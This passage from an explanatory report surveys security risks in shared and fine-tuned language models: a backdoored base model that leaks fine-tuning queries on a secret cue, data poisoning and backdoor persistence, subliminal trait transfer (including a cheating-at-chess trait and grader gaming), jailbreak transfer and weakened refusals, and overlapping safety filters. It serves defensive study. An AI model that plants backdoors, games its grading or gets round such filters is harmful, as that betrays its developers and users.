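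In the engineering example, a rival might know the standard sentence in which the other firm states its lowest acceptable price. The rival could submit documents containing that sentence with a false figure. In the experiments, adding data helped the attacker as long as the attacker knew at least the eight tokens before the secret. But the models and their training data were tiny by current standards, and 64 sentences would be a much smaller share of a modern training set. The attack seems more plausible against a model that a few firms train together.

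### A base model that leaks to its author

A firm can avoid sharing training data with rivals by downloading a public model and fine-tuning its own copy. It then depends on whoever made the base model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed how that author could steal the firm's data:

1. Before release, the author trains the base model to answer a secret cue by repeating queries from its own training data.
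2. The firm fine-tunes the model on private queries and answers, then offers the result to the public.
3. The author sends the cue as an ordinary user. The model still answers with queries like those it was trained on, but these are now the firm's.

The researchers tried this attack on versions of Qwen and Llama with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which they had compromised themselves. They recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private queries word for word, and 94.9% when they knew which words the queries began with. The attack took 2,000 requests for each opening word tried, so trying even 50 words would take 100,000 requests, which an alert firm might notice.

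This is Lampson's case of a service that leaks to its owner, with a public chat window as the channel. His rule that a confined service must keep no memory does not help here, because fine-tuning is meant to make the model retain something about the firm's data.

Checking the model beforehand doesn't work well either. The cue can be a string of nonsense, in which case a firm that asks for training data in plain English gets little more than it would from a clean model. Fine-tuning for longer can make the leak worse. The researchers trace the problem to training the model to predict the queries as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular programs. Training on the answers alone should remove much of the leak, with little downside. Keeping the fine-tuned model inside the firm's own network also prevents the model's author from querying it.

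### What differential privacy promises

Zhang and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one unit of data can influence the result of training. It reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in a single unit, and let *S* be any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

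Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. An attacker can work only with the model that training produced, so the limit covers every possible attack on it, including those not yet invented. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the main limit, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails. If both are zero, the unit has no influence, and larger values allow more.

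If ε = 2 and δ is ignored, including one unit in the training data can make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. A rival might test whether the training data included a particular page from the firm. If the test is positive for 1% of models trained without the page, it can be positive for at most about 7.4% of models trained with it.

A test that allows more false alarms can do better. The greatest possible advantage is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.76 when ε is 2. A developer would need an ε of about 0.1 to limit the advantage to 0.05. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less.

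Developers get this guarantee by changing how the model is trained. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes how each one would adjust the weights, and applies the average adjustment. Private training caps the size of each example's adjustment, then adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of any single example, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

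The guarantee holds for any training data, even data an attacker has tampered with, so the attack in *Truth Serum* could still bring the leakage closer to the limit but not past it.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. It was then the largest such model with public weights. Its guarantee, ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google ran the 50-token test on about a million training passages and found no memorization, even when it allowed small differences. Every earlier Gemma model had memorized a detectable amount.

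The loss of quality was large. These are scores on four standard tests, beside those of a similar Google model without the privacy guarantee and of GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
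| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says the model performs roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. General knowledge suffered most, which makes sense because the noise that hides private details also hides facts that appear in only a few sequences. The developer and its customers bear this loss, while most of the benefit goes to contributors who may never use the model. That is probably a large part of why developers don't train this way more often.

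### Contributors whose text appears many times

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to all of a contributor's data. A 4,000-token tender document fills about four sequences. Google's method of mixing its sources could also include the same document up to seven times, and it counts each copy as a separate unit.

The guarantee weakens quickly as sequences add up, because *k* of them together have only the protection of *k* × ε. Continuing the example of a test that says "yes" for 1% of models trained without the firm's text:

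| Sequences that contain the secret | Combined ε | Highest possible rate of "yes" with the firm's text | Greatest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 54.6% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 |
| 7 | 14 | Over 99.99% | Over 0.999 |

By the third sequence, the mathematical guarantee gives almost no protection. The model may still not leak the secret, and Google's memorization test is some evidence that it wouldn't.

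Developers can remove duplicates before training, which deals with exact copies and reduces memorization in ordinary models too. Deduplication helps less when a firm has mentioned a price in ten differently worded emails. Developers can also filter out private material, as Google did with certain personal information before training VaultGemma. But filters have the same trouble with context as SafeKV's detector.

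A more direct answer is to protect everything one contributor wrote as a single unit. The developer then has to know who wrote what, which is feasible for a firm's customer accounts but seldom for text gathered from the web. Hiding a person's entire output also takes more noise than hiding one page of it, so the model would lose more quality unless there were very many contributors.

The remaining option is to share less by giving each customer its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer trains on that customer's data and uses only for that customer. The base model stays unchanged. The two engineering firms could then use the same base model, but neither could query the other's adapter. Of these options, this one follows least common mechanism most closely, but neither firm's model improves from the other's experience.

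Adapters don't protect the text that trained the base model, which both firms can still try to extract. They also don't prevent theft by a dishonest author of the base model. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack also worked on LoRA, a common type of adapter. A firm can train its adapter with differential privacy, and it could choose to protect each client as a unit because it can identify each client's documents. It would still have to decide how much quality to give up and whether to let outsiders query the resulting model.

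## Poisoned data and traits passed between models with a common ancestor

Someone who contributes to a model's training data can also change what the model does for everyone else, which security researchers call data poisoning. A false entry in an agent's memory has a similar effect while the agent is running, but somebody can find and delete it. Poisoned training data alters the weights, so every developer who copies the weights also copies the alteration.

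Attackers usually poison data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Suppose one of the two engineering firms wants the supplier's shared model to underestimate costs whenever a prompt mentions the other firm's latest project. The supplier's testers would probably miss this backdoor because they wouldn't know which words to type.

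### Counting poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of poisoned documents needed for at least one kind of backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers used to describe the strength of such an attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. An attacker who needed a fixed share would have to plant more documents in each new generation of models, because larger models train on more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of each.

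With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough at any size.

The tested backdoor harmlessly made the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase. The researchers could measure this without further training, whereas many harmful backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies found such backdoors harder to plant. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a behaviour that is easy to plant, in models that are small by current standards. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers harder than writing enough of them.

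There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond gibberish. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the models obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the total data a hundredfold.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

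Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding the right kind of clean data can make an attack much stronger, although the evidence above suggests it should make little difference.

In one experiment, researchers wrote 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for a kind of bird and gets an obsolete name from an 1838 book. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on these examples and then asked it general questions in Michael's name. Only 8.1% of the answers read as if they came from the nineteenth century. They then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice makes the same request and gets a current bird name. The share of old-fashioned answers to Michael rose to 71.9%, while other users rarely got any.

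Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the 600 original examples, the name Michael and the request for a bird always appear together, so the data don't show which of them should trigger an old-fashioned answer. Training tends to link the old-fashioned answers to the request, and the effect vanishes when Michael asks about something else. The clean examples pair the same request with modern answers, so only the name can explain the old-fashioned ones.

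The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. The training examples showed an assistant gaming the way its work is graded, under instructions to do so. The model trained on these alone gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under those instructions, about the same as before training. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%.

The two studies are compatible, because the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. Unrelated examples did not produce the effect and weakened it when the researchers added them to the mixture. But a supplier who checks each contributor's files separately could miss a backdoor, because one firm's files might do almost nothing by themselves and still create one when combined with another firm's innocent files. The supplier would have to test the model trained on the combined files, and would still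 need to guess the trigger.

### When someone else fine-tunes the model

A firm that downloads a poisoned base model usually trains it further on its own data, which sometimes removes the backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models switch from English to German, then fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. The backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Another backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B obey harmful requests, and it took about 100,000 ordinary harmless examples to bring its success rate close to zero.

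Other backdoors have survived further training. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that made a model reveal its confidential instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles correctly 91.55% of the time, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so a firm that checked only accuracy would have missed the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors could persist through standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

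Fine-tuning can even make a backdoor more effective. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted during the first stage of training rarely worked at the end of that stage, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger would appear. The backdoor emerged once supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format, so testing the base model beforehand would have given false reassurance. Training on preferences between answers left the backdoor essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning reduced it modestly at most.

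The most successful removals with few examples came from researchers who knew what the backdoor did and trained directly against it. A firm that doesn't know has to hope that its own data happens to contradict the hidden behaviour. Attackers can also prepare for later training, and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) covers methods for making a backdoor more durable. However, poison made up 0.1% of the training data in the study of emerging backdoors, which is hundreds of times the share that 250 documents make up in a 13-billion-parameter model's data. None of these studies shows that a backdoor from 250 documents would survive the full training of a commercial model.

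### A preference carried by lists of numbers

A careful reader of the training data could at least see the archaic bird names. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the data shows no sign of the trait it passes on. It arises in distillation, a common technique in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The standard experiment works like this:

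1. The researchers take a model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names the owl much more often than before.

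Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when it had harmful tendencies instead of a favourite animal.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and extended it to politicians. They trained each student on 10,000 lists. Because fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's preferences, they also trained control students on lists from a model with no special instruction. A control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher primed to favour Trump.

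The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's lists from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. A more powerful classifier might do better, but no particular number revealed the preference. The order of the numbers seems to matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the effect, as one of the original controls showed.

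Transfer usually fails when the teacher and student come from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preference for owls that did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This is good evidence that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. However, in at least one recent study, by Draganov and colleagues, traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects (cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026).

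### The theorem about a single step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a common starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that makes it better at something, such as expressing a love of owls. The student then takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The theorem shows that the student's step does not point away from the teacher's, so to a first approximation the student either gets better at the same thing or stays the same.

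Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights. Let *J* be a table that gives, for each output the student will copy, how much that output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student reduces the squared difference with a small learning rate η, its first step is

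η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

We can compare the two steps by multiplying the student's change in each weight by the teacher's change in the same weight and adding the results. The total is η‖*J*Δ‖², a positive number times a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose that learning to love owls raises the teacher's first weight by 0.2 and lowers its second by 0.1, and that the output on a number task rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output then rises by 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Training the student to match this rise adjusts each of its weights in proportion to that weight's influence on the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.15 and the second by 0.05. The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but multiplying the student's change in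 each weight by the teacher's and adding the results still gives a positive number (0.15 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.025), which means the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction.

Training finds the adjustment to the student's weights that best reproduces the change in the teacher's output, without any information about what caused that change. Because both models started with the same weights, this adjustment partly retraces the teacher's. In a model with different starting weights, other adjustments would produce the same numbers, and those adjustments need not be related to owls.

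A student can pick up nothing from a change to its teacher if the change has no effect on the outputs that the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained small teacher networks to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up essentially none of the confusion, but students with a simpler design made the mistake about 41% as often as their teachers.

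The guarantee also covers only the student's first step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens in later steps, using an experiment that Cloud and colleagues devised. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognize handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones that mean nothing. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to copy the three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

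The student trained without seeing any digits or labels, but it recognized 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps overlapped, very slightly, with the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that overlap from every step, the student copied the extra outputs just as well but recognized only 10% of digits. At least in this small network, the slight overlap described by the theorem accounts for nearly all of the effect.

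### Disagreements about language models

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. Instructing a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training a student model on numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why transfer between them usually fails. Blank and colleagues don't claim the shift explains everything, since cancelling it in a trained student removed only somewhat more than half of the trait.

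In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile because they found it depends on fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter. Transfer was weak or absent when the adapter was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models with full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then asked the students for their favourite animal under different system prompts. The table gives the highest share of answers that mentioned wolves at any of eight adapter sizes. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

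| System prompt during fine-tuning | Questions under the Qwen prompt | Questions under an empty prompt | Questions under a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (the model's default) | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That seems right for anyone hoping to rely on it, but the results are less reassuring for a firm trying to avoid it, because LoRA is a very common way to fine-tune models. A trait that appears under some system prompts but not others also works much like a backdoor, and a tester who used the wrong prompt would miss it. "Artifact" may also be too strong a word, because the digit-recognizing student had no adapter, and Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method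 OpenAI doesn't disclose.

A smaller dispute concerns the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. Blank and colleagues found transfer in language models only with optimizers that scale the change to each weight separately. They mention another group that found transfer without this scaling, but they could not reproduce that result.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also found that the effect varied by base model. It was strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a French model, and nobody has established why. Even in Qwen, some preferences moved the wrong way. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often. Training on the animal lists also disrupted Qwen more generally, since only about half of its answers to the question still named a single animal as requested.

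### More than favourite animals

The traits in recent experiments are more complicated. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French 23.5% of the time after a woman's name and never after a man's. In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

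In both tests, the students learned from the numbers and also from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each point, which carry more information than text does. Developers who distil their own models have access to these probabilities, but a firm that only collects another company's published text usually does not.

Clarke and colleagues passed a trait between models using only text. They had a teacher model with instructions to answer in German write 5,000 lists containing only numbers for a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number-only lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, and the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

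A trait may pass to a student model without any text from the teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes students that trained only on their own writing, which a judge model with a hidden trait scored. The trait passed to the student in 17 of the 48 designs the researchers tried.

### What a filter can't see

A content filter examines what data means to a reader, but subliminal learning depends on how the data changes a particular set of weights. Two firms that fine-tune the same base model have separate copies that exchange nothing through a server. But if one firm trains its copy on data that the other's copy wrote, an innocent-looking file can become a covert channel. The file carries the information, and the common ancestor makes the receiving copy sensitive to patterns that would usually have no effect on an unrelated model.

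The most direct precaution is to know which model wrote the training data and to prefer a model with a different ancestor from the student's. This usually works, but developers often want a teacher from the same family, and Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that a different ancestor doesn't give full protection. Kitkana and Arora's method of removing the overlap works only if the developer already knows which trait to look for. They also tried keeping the student close to its original behaviour early in training, but this barely helped, reducing the share of digits the student recognized only from 55% to 49%.

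The teachers in these experiments got their traits from instructions or training, and passed them on as a side effect of writing the numbers they were asked for. The same effect occurred between digit-recognizing networks, which are far too simple to intend anything. The experiments therefore don't show that models communicate deliberately or that a teacher can choose what to transmit. They also don't show that two running agents could exchange messages this way, since the students changed only through training on thousands of examples. A person could exploit the effect on purpose by choosing a teacher's trait and releasing its data, which would be an ordinary poisoning attack using data that a filter would be unlikely to recognize as poisoned.

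## Jailbreaks that carry over from a base model to the products built on it

A jailbreak exploits a weakness already in a model's weights, whereas poisoned data and subliminal learning change the weights. Products built on the same weights can therefore share the weakness even if nobody has tampered with anything.

Suppose the two engineering firms each offer their customers an AI assistant. If both assistants run on the same hosted model, they share its weaknesses, because the same weights process every request. A jailbreak might still work in only one of them, since the firms may give the model different instructions or filter its answers differently. If each firm instead fine-tunes its own copy of an open-weight model, the two sets of weights start out identical and then diverge, so only testing can show whether a jailbreak for the original model still works on both. Models from different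 developers have even less in common, and any claim that they share a jailbreak needs separate evidence.

### Models from different developers

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) is the best-known early demonstration of jailbreaks that transfer between models. Its automated method, GCG, searches for text that makes an open model comply with harmful requests, and some of this text also worked on other models. An attacker could therefore prepare a jailbreak on an open model and use it against one whose weights were secret.

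In a recent test, attack text tuned on a small open model rarely worked on leading commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) applied GCG to prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Injections tuned on the open model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded against it 48% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. They succeeded 22% to 36% of the time against larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

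Injections written by people carried over much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful injections on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the less resistant models, never succeeded on Opus.

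The sample of forty-four is small, and contestants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the rates. Still, the difference from GCG is large, probably because GCG tunes its text to the peculiarities of one model, while people exploit how models in general follow instructions. If so, every developer should worry about an attack that succeeds on the most resistant model, though one that succeeds on a weak model may have little bearing on the rest.

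### Relatives compared with strangers

The most direct way to test whether jailbreaks carry over to fine-tunes is to compare jailbreaks prepared on a product's own parent model with jailbreaks prepared without it. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight parent models, each with five fine-tunes for ordinary tasks such as programming and arithmetic. With GCG, jailbreaks prepared on the parent succeeded on an average of 22% of attempts (ranging from 9% to 40% across parents), compared with 13% (1% to 40%) for those prepared without it. The parent's jailbreaks did better for six of the eight parents.

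Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran a more controlled experiment on small models with a billion parameters. They used 25 mixtures of training data, each with three base models from separate training runs. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. Then they sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and compared the models prompt by prompt:

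| What two models had in common | Correlation between the prompts that worked | Reliable jailbreaks that were also reliable on the other model | Pairs with the same most effective jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same training data, but separate base models | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither base model nor training data | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

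A jailbreak counted as reliable if the model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten. Most of the fall in correlation came from training a new base model, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Even when the researchers repeated one training run from the same random starting point, the resulting models behaved much more like separate base models than copies, with a correlation of 0.844. Tiny differences in GPU calculations were enough to change the course of training.

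The percentages in the third column matter more to a firm than the correlations. With a shared base model, the chance that a reliable jailbreak would carry over rose from about 60% to 75%, a real but not enormous difference. The difference might be smaller for commercial products, because the pairs with a common base model differed only in the order of their safety examples, and two firms' fine-tunes would probably have less in common. But it might also be larger, because the unrelated models had the same design and safety training, and models from rival developers would probably have less in common too. The researchers' automatic judge missed many refusals, although people who labelled answers from four of the models found the same pattern.

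Jailbreaks that work on a base model can fail completely on a fine-tuned version. In *Snare* (2026), jailbreak text optimised on three families of base models did not work at all on versions with a LoRA adapter. However, the adapters seem to have come from the paper's own defence against such attacks, so this doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would give the same protection.

### Shared representations

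One explanation for these patterns is that related models process text in similar ways. At each layer, a model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a representation. If two models produce similar representations of the same texts, an input that jailbreaks one may also jailbreak the other.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity score was the number of prompt-neighbour links the two models shared, divided by the number that appeared in either model. If the models agreed on 50 of every 100 neighbours, the score would be 50/150, or 0.33.

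The researchers also tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. Whenever two models had very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. Among less similar pairs, the results varied widely. Similar representations therefore seem to be enough for jailbreaks to carry over, but jailbreaks can also carry over between less similar models.

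Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity was the cause by increasing it. For each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. The experiment is good evidence for the explanation but not conclusive, because training on a teacher's answers changes more than the student's representations.

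*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that, within model families, GCG jailbreaks carried over more often between models with more similar representations of harmful prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs shared slightly fewer jailbreaks. The two studies measured similarity differently and used different jailbreaks, which may account for some of the disagreement. For now, shared representations explain why jailbreaks carry over within a model family better than why they carry over between developers.

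Wertheizer and colleagues also built a defence on this idea, an adapter that makes a model represent harmful prompts differently from another model. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from other models on the open model Mistral-7B from 36% to 1.1%. The adapter is also trained to make the model refuse, so the change in representations can't explain the whole drop. When attackers could tune their attacks on the defended weights, one type of attack still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time against the two largest models tested.

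### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

A fine-tuned model can also be less safe than its parent, so a user may not need a jailbreak. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that training on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals, though less than training on harmful data does. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarizes later studies that found the same problem in several model families and in models adapted for medicine, finance and law.

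*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety training. A firm can't prevent this by screening its data for toxic content, because the examples contain none.

Part of the reason seems to be that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where the model starts either to refuse or to help. Suppose one of the engineering firms trains a model on 5,000 technical questions, each followed by a direct answer. Every example trains the model to start by helping, and none trains it to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an earlier finding that harmless examples do more damage to safety if the model represents them much as it represents harmful ones.

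A firm can reduce the damage by including refusals in its training data. Angell and colleagues added 5,120 such examples in their experiment so that the student models would keep their safeguards. The firm should also test the finished product, since the base model's safety record may no longer apply. One test may not be enough. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that safety test results varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning. They think most well-meaning developers don't know that fine-tuning has made their models less safe.

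### One repair or thousands

When somebody finds a jailbreak in a shared hosted model, the provider can retrain the model or put a new filter in front of it, and every product that uses the model gets the fix without its owner doing anything. This is a major advantage of sharing, and Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that shared mechanisms are easier to upgrade.

Anthropic has already replaced a shared filter in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original filter, a pair of classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules so that it could update them as threats changed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past these classifiers and describes a new system that judges each answer together with the request.

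Both systems cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers looked for attacks that would get detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on a version of the old system, or 0.0187 per thousand, and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system, or 0.005 per thousand. Finding one more attack on the new system would have doubled its rate, so the improvement could be much smaller than it looks.

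A shared filter also makes the same mistakes in every product that uses it. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests may have deserved refusal, but a customer whose legitimate work resembles a forbidden subject could have requests flagged far more often than average.

The filter works even if the model behind it remains vulnerable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, and most of those jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current production classifiers. This protection matters more as models improve. The most capable model tested, Opus 4.6, lost little of its ability under nearly all the jailbreaks when set to its maximum thinking level, whereas weaker models gave noticeably worse answers when jailbroken.

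The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't install it on anyone else's computer. A firm that has fine-tuned the old version must apply a patch or repeat its fine-tuning on the new one, then test the result. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small open models on Hugging Face. An organization that wants to reuse one must decide whether to deploy, block or patch it, often without a full account of how its maker trained it. Some makers removed the refusals on purpose and would not want a repair.

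Other counts suggest how far a flaw in one model could spread. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that had been flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 had served as the base for other models, but they had 419 fine-tuned descendants. These counts don't show whether the descendants inherited the flaws, or how many owners would install a fix. Even if every honest owner installed one, an attacker could keep using the old weights.

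### Adding another filter

A firm can add its own safeguards to its provider's. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks should get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% will still get through.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this with 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's live database. Four of the filters were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in text:

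| Filters | Missed by each alone | Expected to be missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent filters, *n* = ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the share that both filters miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of what an independent one would have. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about two independent filters.

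One judge was GPT-5.5 and the other three were Claude models, yet the mistakes of every pair overlapped, so using a second judge from another developer didn't make its mistakes independent. Some actions are hard to recognize as dangerous, and this accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

The fixed rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from areas they were not written for. Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the filters, and an attacker who knew the rules could evade them.

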